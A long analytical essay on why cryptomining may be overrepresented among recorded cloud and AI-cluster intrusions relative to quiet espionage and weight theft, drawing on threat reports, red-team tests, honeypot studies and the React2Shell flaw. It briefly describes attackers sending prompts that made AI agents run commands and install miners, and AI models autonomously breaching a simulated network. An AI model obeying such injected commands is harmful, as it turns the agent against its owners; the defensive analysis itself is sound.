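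In the H1 2024 edition, Google Cloud warned that mining's dominance "risks overshadowing an insidious trend" of intruders using hijacked cloud accounts to try to infect third parties. These attempts made up over 25% of incidents in 2023. But the accompanying chart again had no category for data theft. Its categories were mining, intrusion attempts, denial of service, leaked account credentials and "other". A separate chapter describes data theft cases from several cloud providers but doesn't give data theft's share of incidents.

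For the second half of 2024, Google replaced all the categories. Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025) attributes 62.2% of the observed impact to attempted lateral movement (trying to get from one machine or account to others), 13.7% to searches for private keys, and 11.3% to the manipulation of access tokens. It does not list cryptomining. In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, Chuvakin joked, "not sure what happened to cryptomining, I think we fixed it".

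A more likely explanation is that Google had stopped classifying intrusions by their outcome and started classifying the steps within them. A cryptocurrency miner who spreads to a second machine would now count as lateral movement. The new chart also appears to count something smaller than an intrusion. Two of its slices differ by 0.2 percentage points, which requires a total of more than 330 cases, but the percentages for routes of entry in the same six months fit a total of only 35.

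Mining had not stopped. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes intruders installing XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner, within about 48 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in web software, in late 2025. For Google's own cloud, however, this edition breaks down only how intruders got in. According to a note under the chart, the data reflect a subset of observed activity and may not represent all customers. The same caution would also have suited the 2021 figures.

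By the second half of 2026, AI systems had become a subject of their own in threat reports. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) discussed attackers' use of and interest in AI. According to AzerNEWS's *Google*, Google found that attackers increasingly target proprietary models and source code for espionage, extortion and theft of resources. In August, the security firm CrowdStrike had reported that intruders were exploiting AI server software both to steal configuration data and to install miners, according to Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026). These accounts confirm that loud and quiet uses of AI systems coexist, but they don't give the proportions.

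### What Mandiant's investigators found in late 2025

The H1 2026 edition breaks incidents down by purpose, but the figures come from Mandiant's casework, not from Google's own cloud. They cover incidents from the second half of 2025 that involved major cloud platforms or online software such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365. Intruders targeted data in 73% of these incidents. They stole it without immediately attempting extortion in 45% of all incidents, and there were signs of extortion in the other 28%. Fraud and the theft of money made up 15%, hijacked resources 5%, ransomware 3% and other purposes 4%.

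The 45% describes cases as they stood during Mandiant's investigations, and some of the thieves may have sent a demand later. The category includes criminals who searched victims' mailboxes for account information, and intruders who obtained access tokens for a connected application, Salesloft Drift, and used them to steal customer records in bulk from Salesforce. It also includes espionage. An Iran-linked group spent over two years inside one victim's systems and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data, and intruders linked to a Chinese state-backed group collected source code for at least 18 months before anyone noticed. Google Cloud doesn't give the share of cases that were espionage, but all of these intrusions were quiet, at least until a demand arrived.

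Google's examples of the 5% are intruders who hosted phishing pages on a victim's SharePoint, a Microsoft service for sharing documents, and intruders who sent fraudulent text messages through a victim's account with a communications service such as Twilio. Google does not mention mining, so the 5% is not a count of miners either, though some miners could be among the 5% or among the 4% with other purposes. Since the categories add up to 100%, each case presumably has one label, and the share labelled as mining could be anything from zero to 9%.

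Intruders can also hijack computing power for purposes other than mining. Help Net Security describes a case in which attackers with administrative access to a cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests to language models within two minutes, at the victim's expense. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on Google's September findings, a Chinese espionage group known as UNC6508 steals AI research from North American institutions and also runs open models on its victims' cloud machines. An investigator who could give that intrusion only one label would have to choose between espionage and hijacked resources. That choice would affect the statistics, and so would the extra computing load, because it might lead to the intrusion being detected.

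### Whether detection can explain the gap

Suppose Google's 50 machines and Mandiant's cases came from the same pool of intrusions, and the two companies saw different parts of it. If none of the 50 machines was a quiet case, quiet cases could still make up as much as 5.8% of the pool Google drew from, or one for about every 15 mining cases. In Mandiant's figures, there is at most one mining case for every five thefts without extortion. To explain the difference, selection would have to favour mining about 75 times more strongly in Google's sample than in Mandiant's.

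Unequal detection could explain part of that factor, but other differences between the samples could produce a large gap even if defenders detected every intrusion.

A company is likely to pay for a Mandiant investigation when it fears losing more than the fee, so many of the cryptocurrency miners that owners find and delete probably never enter Mandiant's figures. This is also a selection effect, but it occurs after detection.

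The two samples also cover different kinds of system. Someone with a stolen Salesforce token can export a customer list but can't install XMRig, because Salesforce doesn't give its customers a machine to run it on. Part of Mandiant's caseload therefore comes from systems where ordinary mining is impossible. Google's 50 machines could all run a miner, but many may have held nothing worth stealing.

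The samples are also four years apart, and the ways intruders got into Google's cloud changed in that time. Weak or missing credentials fell from 48% of entries in 2021 to 27.2% in the second half of 2025. Google suggests that safer default settings and better protection of credentials may have closed off some of the easier routes. Such changes could alter the mix of intruders even if defenders' ability to detect them stayed the same.

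The H1 2026 edition allows a comparison of the two populations over the same six months, but only by route of entry. Intruders exploited software flaws in 44.5% of the cases on Google's cloud and in 2% of Mandiant's. In 83% of Mandiant's cases, they got in through identity problems, such as phishing, stolen credentials or a trusted supplier's access. The simpler explanation for this difference is that the two companies mostly deal with different intruders in different systems. Detection might also contribute, if miners favour software flaws and Google is especially good at finding miners.

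The gap between 86% and 5% therefore can't be converted into a detection ratio, but it does show that the 2021 figure doesn't represent cloud intrusions in general. In Mandiant's casework, theft without extortion was the largest category, and mining was too rare to be listed among the examples. Victims with the means and motive to investigate do discover quiet intrusions, in some cases after years.

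Neither sample counts AI clusters separately. A cluster can run a miner, like Google's 50 machines, and its owner may have data worth the cost of an investigation, like many of Mandiant's clients. The true mix of intrusions on clusters could differ substantially from either figure.

It is fairer to compare intruders who share a victim, because they face the same systems and security budget over the same period. Mandiant (2022) describes such a case from its work on break-ins at Microsoft Exchange email servers. A criminal group had installed mining programs, and investigating them led to the discovery of two state-backed groups in the same environments.

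## Studies of how intrusions are discovered and published

Mandiant found the two state-backed groups in the Exchange case because it was investigating a miner that belonged to someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) shows how victims more commonly learn of intrusions, based on the firm's investigations of "targeted attack activity" in 2025. The victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases. An outsider, such as the police or another company, told the victim in 34%, and the intruder did so in 14%.

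Nearly half of these victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else. Counting intrusions that nobody has found would lower the share that victims discovered themselves. But a company that finds and removes an intruder without help may never hire Mandiant, and counting those cases would raise that share.

Ransomware accounts for much of the last category, since extortionists have to contact their victims. In ransomware cases, the intruder was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Ransomware could therefore make up at most about 32% of all cases (14 ÷ 44), even if every such message in Mandiant's data came from a ransomware case. Outsiders were first to report between 34% and 43% of the known intrusions that didn't involve ransomware. The lower figure applies if there was hardly any ransomware, and the higher one if ransomware made up 32% of cases.

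However, outsiders can discover an intrusion only if they can see some evidence of it. The police may seize a server that holds stolen files, or a security company may recognize an intruder's internet address from an earlier case. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency in a public pool and scans other networks leaves more evidence for outsiders than one who copies a single developer's model weights and never offers them for sale.

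### What dwell times leave out

The median dwell time, which is the time from entry to discovery, was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities.

An intrusion that nobody finds has no recorded dwell time, so these medians describe only the intruders who were caught. Suppose ten spies enter ten clusters. The owners find five of them, after 30, 60, 122, 250 and 400 days, and never find the others. The published median would be 122 days, but the median time to discovery for all ten would be more than 400 days.

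Better detection can raise the published median dwell time. If one of the other owners finally finds a spy after 900 days, the median of the known cases rises from 122 to 186 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, compared with 8% the year before. Either more spies broke in or more victims caught them, and the median dwell time does not show which.

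The 14-day figure is also a poor guide to mining. Scanning the internet and installing a miner on every open server isn't a targeted attack in the usual sense, so Mandiant's sample may leave out much of this activity. The report does cover some opportunistic break-ins, by criminals who then hand the access to ransomware groups. But miners are not among its five largest categories of malware. Backdoors, programs that let an intruder return, make up 36%, and credential stealers 9%. These are percentages of malware families, not infections, so a miner such as XMRig would count once even if Mandiant had found it in a hundred cases.

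The 14-day figure covers espionage as well as ransomware and other crimes, so comparing it with the 122 days for espionage suggests that spies stay hidden longer than the average intruder Mandiant investigates. The gap between spies and cryptocurrency miners could be much wider, particularly where a mining alert goes off on the first day.

### Evidence that expires

Long intrusions are harder to reconstruct as well as harder to find. Mandiant's clearest example is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network appliances. Its cases had an average dwell time of 393 days, while many organizations keep logs for only 90. In an average case, the surviving logs would start about 300 days after the break-in and cover less than a quarter of the intruder's stay. (The 393 days are a mean, so they aren't directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage.)

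Most companies monitor their ordinary computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and raises alerts. Routers and the gateways employees use to connect from home typically can't run it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that these devices have little storage and that the BRICKSTORM backdoor runs in memory, so investigators may find few traces even when they know where to look. BRICKSTORM also routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups.

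Security software can also miss intrusions into hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. According to Mandiant, intruders who control a hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine, so the security software inside it has nothing to record. The copy includes any model weights stored on the disk.

Some intruders also clear logs and disguise their changes to files, so the victim may be unable to establish how they got in or what they took. Mandiant warns that such victims may have to assume the worst and disclose it. Missing evidence can therefore add thefts to the record that may not have happened, as well as keep real ones out when victims report only what they can prove.

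A 90-day limit on log retention affects espionage cases far more than cryptocurrency mining that the owner notices within weeks. The median espionage case in 2025 lasted 122 days, so more than half of those cases would have outlasted 90-day logs. If investigators date a break-in from the earliest surviving trace, short retention also makes the measured dwell time too short.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence investigators lose when logs are missing. They built artificial logs for 56 attacks modelled on published reports about state-backed and other skilled groups. The logs contain 16.4 million records, of which less than 0.07% come from the attacks and the rest from normal activity. For each step of an attack, such as creating a file, they specified which combinations of records would prove it. They then removed records in several ways and counted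 how many steps the remaining records could still prove. The main experiments used ten of the attacks.

| Records available | Attack steps that they could prove |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| All endpoint records, but a random half of groups of network events | 94.7% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% |
| All except those needed to prove one chosen step | 85.3% |
| Only the last 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
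| Network records only | 37.3% |

The last row is closest to an investigation of an appliance without EDR. Removing the endpoint records hurt the results far more than removing the network records, because network traffic rarely identifies the program or file involved. Short retention is probably a bigger problem in long intrusions than its row suggests. The ten attacks had a median length of under five hours, so an eight-hour log could cover all of a typical one, whereas a 90-day log can't cover all of a year-long intrusion.

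Investigators also have to find the evidence that exists. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents three alerts, one from the attack and two false, and asked them to work out what had happened. With complete logs, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable attack steps, compared with 16.4% from looking up the alerts alone. Across eleven models and all the logging conditions, the average was 44.3%, and the agents' final reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. The experiment can't measure how often defenders would have started an investigation, because every agent received a real alert.

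### Tests with a known number of intrusions

Organizations sometimes invite a red team, a group of testers, to break in as real intruders would. The testers know when they got in and what they did. If enough organizations took part, the share that noticed the intrusion within a given time would be a direct estimate of the probability of detection in that time. The American agency CISA has published the results of several such tests.

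CISA (2023) described an organization that had a "mature cyber posture" but never detected the testers, even when they tried to provoke a response. That year CISA also broke into a federal agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, which measures how long an intruder could stay. Nobody noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. CISA found that the agency had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively. It also criticized the agency's "known-bad" approach to detection, which looks for familiar malware and network activity.

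CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a third test, which had a more mixed result. The testers got in through a web shell, a script that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. Someone else had left it there, probably during an earlier security exercise, and the defenders didn't know about it. The defenders detected much of the testers' activity on Linux machines, but only after CISA had officially notified them of the flaw that led to the web shell. Over several weeks, they then removed the testers from all but four hosts, but they didn't challenge much of the activity on Windows machines.

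One of the defenders' discoveries is encouraging for owners of AI clusters, most of which run Linux. The testers had found a powerful login key and used it to enter several machines. The defenders noticed because the timing and length of the key's use were unusual. Owners who know what normal use looks like may therefore be able to detect stolen credentials when someone uses them.

In August 2026, CISA published two more tests, which it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the testers tricked employees at a water utility and a government organization into giving them access to workstations. The utility's security staff isolated the three affected machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, but nobody stopped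 the testers at the government organization from moving on to sensitive business systems and cloud resources.

The government organization's software had detected some of this. The testers got into the security staff's email and watched the alerts arrive, marked as low or medium severity, and get no response. Thousands of false alarms, some marked as more serious, had obscured the real ones. This isn't unusual; Wang and colleagues cite a study of a working security centre in which only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. A program that can recognize quiet intrusions therefore does little to raise the probability of detection if the staff can't tell its alerts from the false alarms.

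The water utility stopped the testers so quickly that staff who knew about the exercise gave them a machine from which to continue. The testers then reached business systems and cloud resources, and the defenders did not catch them again until they reached a gateway near the industrial equipment. An intruder who starts with a stolen token, as many do in the cloud, may skip the step that the utility detected well. Both organizations lacked a process for revoking stolen tokens.

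In one of these five tests, the organization noticed the initial break-in and contained it without help. That gives a detection probability of 20%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. The sample also isn't random, because the organizations in the 2024 and 2026 tests had asked CISA to test them, and CISA publishes few of its results, possibly favouring those with the most useful lessons. None of the five tests targeted an AI cluster.

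The tests also lack a comparison with mining, so they can't supply a detection ratio, and their details support both high and low estimates. The federal agency's practice of looking for known malware would have worked well against XMRig, which every security company knows, and badly against testers who brought their own tools. That implies a high ratio. But an organization that misses even deliberate attempts to provoke a response might also miss a miner until the bill arrives, in which case the ratio could be close to 1.

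A fair test would simulate both kinds of intrusion at the same organizations. Testers could run a harmless program that loads the processors as a miner would, and separately copy a dummy file of weights. If 24 of 30 organizations noticed the program within a month and 4 noticed the copying, the detection ratio for that month would be 6. A cloud provider could run such a test fairly cheaply on volunteers' clusters.

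### Whether missing attacks resemble slow ones

SILENTSHIELD shows that discovery would have taken at least five months, but not exactly how long, because the test ended first. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival models, which estimate the chance that an event happens on a given day if it hasn't happened yet, and how that chance depends on a patient's characteristics.

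Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, applied such models to the delay between an attack and its disclosure. The data cover attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Oppenheimer added the date of each attack, the date of the first media report, and details of the attacker and technique. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack affected the confidentiality of information, its integrity (whether anyone had altered it) or its availability.

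Such differences in delay affect which attacks are still secret. If criminals' attacks had a 1% chance of becoming public each day and states' attacks 0.5%, then 3% of the criminal attacks and 16% of the state ones would still be secret after a year, and states would be heavily overrepresented among them. (These rates are invented, not Oppenheimer's estimates.)

Oppenheimer argues from the delays that attacks missing from public reports probably share the features of those that take longest to surface. Missing attacks are therefore least likely to come from non-state actors or to target availability. Cryptojacking is mostly done by criminals, and it most resembles an attack on availability because it takes computing power away from its owner. If the argument holds for AI clusters, the missing intrusions should involve theft and espionage relatively often and cryptojacking relatively rarely.

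The argument depends on the assumption that attacks disclosed late resemble those never disclosed. This can't be tested with these data, because every attack in them eventually became public. Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they treat people who answer after several reminders as a guide to people who never answer. The assumption is plausible if all attacks of one kind have the same daily chance of disclosure, since the undisclosed attacks are then simply those that haven't surfaced yet.

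Estimating the number of undiscovered intrusions from discovery delays can fail when attacks are found either quickly or not at all. An intruder who copies a set of keys and leaves within minutes may be visible only in the logs. Once the logs expire after 90 days, the owner has little chance of discovering the theft. The known thefts will all have been found quickly, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that few are missing from the record.

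Suppose there are 1,000 thefts of keys, of which owners notice 5%, always within 90 days, and 100 long-term spying operations, of which half are discovered, always after a year or more. The record will show 50 quick discoveries and 50 slow ones. Of the 1,000 missing cases, 950 are thefts of keys, although Oppenheimer's reasoning would predict that the missing cases resemble the spying operations. The broader conclusion still holds in this example, since theft and spying both affect confidentiality, but anyone who used that reasoning to decide what to search for would look for the wrong kind of intruder.

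Amir, Levi and Tsafrir (2018) came closer to observing missing attacks. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. The withheld attacks were associated with a fall of about 3.6% in the company's equity value, so companies weren't withholding only trivial cases. This supports the idea that missing attacks differ from those that companies promptly disclose. But the study could include only withheld attacks that had eventually surfaced, and those that are still secret may differ from both groups.

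UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research that found breaches are taking progressively longer to surface. If so, an analyst who assumed that recent attacks surface as quickly as older ones did would underestimate how many recent attacks are still missing from the record.

Findings about governments are also hard to apply to AI clusters. The delay before the first media report includes both the time taken to discover an attack and the time the victim keeps quiet about it. Governments may have diplomatic reasons for silence or publicity that companies lack. Oppenheimer's results are good evidence that public data are biased against some state activity, but they don't show how much of that bias comes from poor detection.

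### What security firms choose to publish

The bias can also favour espionage over cryptomining, because espionage makes a better story. Much of what the public knows about intrusions comes from companies that sell protection against them. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, collected 700 public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. The firms' public reports are free and serve largely to advertise their private reports and protection services.

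Maschmeyer and colleagues used public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent firm to identify three things that make a case attractive to publish: an attack that does something new, a prominent victim, or a prominent attacker. They expected the firms to neglect attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, who have little money for security products. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed such an attack, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject.

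Those percentages don't prove neglect, since nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks civil society suffers. The independent centres aren't a neutral standard either because, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, they deliberately concentrate on civil society. Individual cases are more persuasive. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one campaign linked to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. SecureWorks, a security firm, put the share at 36% in another. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. If civil society targets were common in most of APT28's campaigns, a complete account of almost any campaign would have mentioned some.

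Another case comes close to a natural experiment. Citizen Lab described a campaign against Tibetan activists that used simple methods and had cost the attackers only about $1,000. No security firm had reported on it. Six months later, the firm Recorded Future published a detailed report on the same attackers, who were still targeting Tibetans but with more sophisticated methods. Since the victims were much the same, the new methods probably prompted the security firm's report, although Citizen Lab's report may also have drawn attention to the group.

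News coverage is uneven too. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* notes that an attack that disrupted the 2018 Olympics received more than 2,000 news stories, while some other operations are not covered extensively. Oppenheimer's disclosure dates come from the media, so uneven coverage could affect that study.

Ordinary cryptocurrency mining rates poorly on all three of the firms' criteria because the software is familiar, the victims are whoever left a server open, and the attackers are usually unknown criminals. A collection of threat reports therefore probably overstates espionage relative to mining. *A tale of two cybers* can't measure by how much, because its dataset includes only targeted threats, which excludes most mining.

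The effect could be large enough to reverse the bias from detection. Suppose mining is nine times as likely as spying to be discovered, but security firms write up half of the spying cases they find and only one in 200 of the mining cases. A discovered mining case is then 0.01 times as likely to be published as a discovered spying case, and multiplying by nine gives 0.09. Published reports would therefore understate the odds of mining to spying by a factor of about 11. These numbers are invented, but a firm that removes thousands of miners a year can't write a report on each.

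M-Trends is less vulnerable to this problem than a collection of individual reports, because its percentages cover the firm's caseload, not just the cases that make a good story. Its bias comes mainly from which victims hire Mandiant. High-tech companies accounted for 17% of its investigations in 2025, more than any other sector, so the caseload may include more companies that resemble AI developers than a list of neglected cloud servers would.

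Reports about AI clusters may also be an exception to the general pattern. Because these systems are new and expensive, security firms have a reason to publish cases of familiar mining software on them that they would ignore on an ordinary web server. They have at least as much reason to publish a case of state spying at a well-known AI developer, since both the victim and the attacker are prominent. If reports of such spying are scarce, lack of interest among security firms is unlikely to be the reason. The spying may be rare or undiscovered, or the firms may have found it while working for clients who insisted on secrecy.

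## Decoy servers and flaws used by several kinds of attacker

A honeypot has no real users, so its operator can log every visitor, including those who would never have slowed down a real server. A researcher who publishes totals for the whole period also isn't choosing cases for their news value. If mining dominated these logs too, unequal detection couldn't fully explain why mining dominates the record.

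Miners do turn up on decoy AI servers. But most visitors only look around, and it is hard to tell what they wanted.

### What visitors to decoy AI servers do

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports detailed counts from a decoy that imitates Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password by default. The researchers put two copies of the decoy on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple arithmetic. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

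About 79% of the requests were only for the program's version or for details of its models. Another 19% contained text for a model to process, usually something trivial such as a multiplication, probably to test whether a working model was there. The remaining 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models.

Instructions to install miners arrived inside requests to create a model. The decoys received 121 such requests from 16 addresses, and some of those had other purposes, such as making the model send its users pleas for bitcoin. Mining therefore accounts for at most 0.04% of all requests and 0.6% of all addresses. By comparison, 55 requests contained file paths, some of which led to cloud credentials or private login keys.

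Mining doesn't lead in these figures, but they are also a poor measure of theft. Visitors typically made two or three requests to a decoy, too few to reveal a purpose. One address made 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of the total, so the shares depend heavily on whether an analyst counts requests or addresses. The decoys also had no model behind them and couldn't run a visitor's code, so a thief would have found no file to copy, and a miner who checked before installing anything would have found no computing power to use.

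Intruders got further on the decoys in Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. They installed miners on decoys of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from several companies and stores the keys for them. In another campaign, intruders sent AI agents prompts designed to make the agents run commands, and the successful sessions ended with the intruders installing the miner XMRig. Wiz recorded these miners without relying on an owner to notice a slow server or a high bill. Mining on open AI servers is therefore common, not just easy to notice, though Wiz doesn't say how many sessions involved it and may have written up the campaigns it found most interesting.

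Thieves visited the same decoys. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, so a defender who checks which files an intruder opened would miss the theft. Intruders also asked which company's model was behind the gateway. According to Wiz, the answer helps them decide whether to steal the key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on.

Techzine reports that the firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Pillar connected them to an operation that finds other people's open AI servers, checks that they work and sells access to them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who set up Strix, an AI agent for testing security, on a hijacked server, directed it at a French online shop and instructed it to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

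Zenity calls this kind of theft the evolution of the cryptominer. Like mining, it uses the victim's processors or raises their bill, so the victim has a fair chance of noticing. If such theft replaces mining, mining's share of the record could fall without any increase in quiet intrusions.

Other sessions could have had several purposes. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* covers decoy Ollama servers run by the security firm GreyNoise from October 2025 to January 2026. In one campaign, attackers tried to make the servers connect to addresses they controlled. A connection shows that the method works but not what the attacker would do next. The campaign peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, possibly because fewer defenders would be watching.

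### Intruders a decoy won't attract

People who scan the internet for any open server will reach some decoys but often miss others. In Elzer and colleagues' data, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. Someone who wants one company's models starts with that company's networks, staff and suppliers, and has no reason to contact an unadvertised server in Frankfurt.

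A honeypot log would therefore probably show no sign of spies whether or not they are inside the clusters of major AI developers. The lack of such signs is evidence only against spies who scan widely and then do something recognizable, since two requests from a rented address look much the same whether a government or a student sent them.

An AI developer could put a decoy where a spy would look, such as a fake checkpoint in its own storage. No job would use the checkpoint, so opening it could trigger an alert. Results from enough developers would be better evidence about spying than millions of requests to open servers.

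### Who used React2Shell

A flaw that many intruders use at once gives another view of the mix of attackers, because they all start with the same access. React2Shell, the flaw in web software that miners exploited in late 2025, let anyone run code on a vulnerable server with a single web request and no password. It became public on 3 December, and attackers began exploiting it the same day, according to SecurityWeek. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted break-ins within hours, some from infrastructure associated with Asian threat groups.

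Google Cloud reported that miners were using the React2Shell flaw within about two days. Google also observed five China-linked groups using it, according to SecurityWeek. *Multiple Threat Actors Race to Exploit React2Shell Across Espionage and Criminal Operations*, Larsen's summary of findings by Google's threat intelligence team, describes spies and criminals exploiting the flaw in the same week. The PCPJack worm, which SentinelLABS discovered in April 2026, still used it to spread.

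Microsoft (2025) found that most successful uses of the flaw came from red teams. Most of the programs that real attackers delivered were cryptocurrency miners.

| Who used the flaw | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, two Chinese groups | Started exploiting it shortly after disclosure | Amazon, cited by SecurityWeek |
| China-linked espionage groups, including UNC6600 and UNC6603 | Installed custom backdoors and tunnelling tools, such as MINOCAT and HISONIC | Larsen |
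| Criminals seeking money | Installed XMRig, often in disguise | Larsen |
| The operator of PCPJack | Spread a worm that steals credentials | SentinelLABS |
| Red teams | Tested their clients' defences | Microsoft |

State-backed spies use the same openings as miners, and just as quickly. The number of servers each group entered is much less clear, because Microsoft's finding concerns the programs that attackers delivered, and Google counted groups. One espionage group could have entered a few servers or thousands. The table also includes only spies that researchers could recognize, in some cases by their custom tools. A spy who used the flaw to copy keys and installed nothing would be much harder to identify.

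A Japanese case shows how a visible intruder can lead investigators to others. In *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, Kino and Yano (2026) describe several attackers who used the flaw against one victim, whose website was defaced. They warn that more serious compromises may accompany such visible damage, and that installing the update isn't enough because someone may already be inside. An owner who only restored the web page and installed the update would have blocked further entry through the flaw without looking for the other intruders.

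### Flaws in AI software

React2Shell affects websites in general, but intruders have used flaws in AI software in similarly varied ways. In some versions of LiteLLM, an intruder could run any command through the feature that tests a connection to an outside tool. Intruders used this flaw to install a miner on Wiz's decoys. The program then reported that the connection test had succeeded and deleted its own files while the miner kept running in memory. Wiz also reports that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with a second one, which removes the need for a password.

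Microsoft (2026) investigated a real LiteLLM server that intruders had probably entered through the same two flaws. The intruders collected passwords and keys, took data from the server's database, set up a way to keep their access and installed a miner. An owner who noticed the load and removed the miner would still have had to replace every key on the gateway.

These LiteLLM cases involve crime, or at least activity common among criminals. In its account, Wiz attributes none of the attacks to a state. The best evidence that spies and cryptocurrency miners exploit the same flaws therefore comes from React2Shell and the Exchange servers that Mandiant investigated, neither of which is AI software.

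The PCPJack worm shows that a criminal can attack AI clusters on a large scale without mining cryptocurrency. SentinelLABS found it through a search rule on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, so the discovery didn't depend on a victim noticing heavy processor use. The operator evidently wasn't after one company's models, since the worm takes its targets from the website names in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It keeps a list of up to 15 million names to avoid scanning the same site twice.

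The worm leaves different traces on different systems. It installs itself on Ray clusters, but when it finds an open Kubernetes interface by scanning the internet, it copies the stored secrets and installs nothing. A second set of tools on the same server looks for OpenAI and Anthropic keys, among many others. SentinelLABS thinks the operator probably makes money from spam, fraud, extortion or the resale of access. The firm doesn't say how many systems the worm infected, so the case can't show whether theft without mining is common.

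The PCPJack worm removes rival tools, including a miner belonging to a group called TeamPCP, and reports to its operator whether the removal worked. On a cluster where TeamPCP had been mining, the owner might see the processor load drop and the service speed up just as the credential-stealing worm took over. Anyone who watched only the load would conclude that the problem had gone away.

### From opportunity to use

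If miners got into a cluster, that is strong evidence that spies could have too. If a stranger with an automated tool can enter, a government's hackers can as well, and React2Shell shows that they have the tools and watch for new flaws. The exceptions are that a miner may have closed the entrance to keep rivals out, or may have reached only a machine with nothing of interest on it, but the owner would need evidence of either before ruling out a spy.

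"So spies did" is a much weaker inference, and its strength depends on whose cluster it is. Suppose that there are 20,000 open AI servers and that miners enter half of them at random. Twenty of the 20,000 belong to organizations whose models or research a government wants, and spies enter all twenty but no others. About ten of the 10,000 servers with miners will then have had a spy as well, or 0.1%. For the owner of one of the twenty, the probability is 100%, with or without a miner. (The numbers are invented, although Elzer and colleagues do cite a search that found nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet.)

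In this example, the miner's presence shows that the server was open but is no evidence of whether a spy came. In practice it would be weak evidence that one did, because an owner who left the server open to miners also left it open to spies.

Spies may be less selective than the example assumes. Google Cloud's head of threat intelligence has said that government-backed groups want access to as many networks as possible, and the rush to use React2Shell suggests that some break in first and decide later which access is worth keeping. That would raise the example's 0.1% and produce many brief, shallow intrusions, which do less harm than long ones but may be even harder to find.

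The second consideration is that spying takes more skilled work than mining. Using a published flaw takes little skill, as the number of miners shows. The harder work comes afterwards, when somebody has to work out whose server it is, find the machine that holds the data, copy the data without raising an alarm and perhaps come back for months. A miner can automate nearly everything because every server offers the same processor time, while a spy is looking for different data on each network. A government with enough skilled people for 50 long operations a year can't run a thousand more just because another thousand servers are open.

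A spy may also have better ways in. In Mandiant's cloud investigations from late 2025, the intruders got in through phishing by phone, email or other means in 31% of cases, through a third party the victim trusted in 21%, with stolen credentials in 21% and with an insider's help in 7%. These figures cover criminals as well as spies. Few of the intruders used software flaws, but spies will use an old, easy one if the target they want has it, as an Iranian espionage group did with an Exchange flaw from 2020.

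The other ways in matter most at companies that have closed the easy ones. An AI developer with no open servers may never find a cryptocurrency miner, because its defences work against people who scan for such servers. Those defences don't stop a spy who persuades an engineer to hand over a login or steals a supplier's token. Finding no miners is therefore weak evidence that there are no spies, particularly at companies whose models a government would most like to have.

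### What skilled intrusion costs now

AI could make skilled work much cheaper. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the institute had put no deliberate weakness in it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal.

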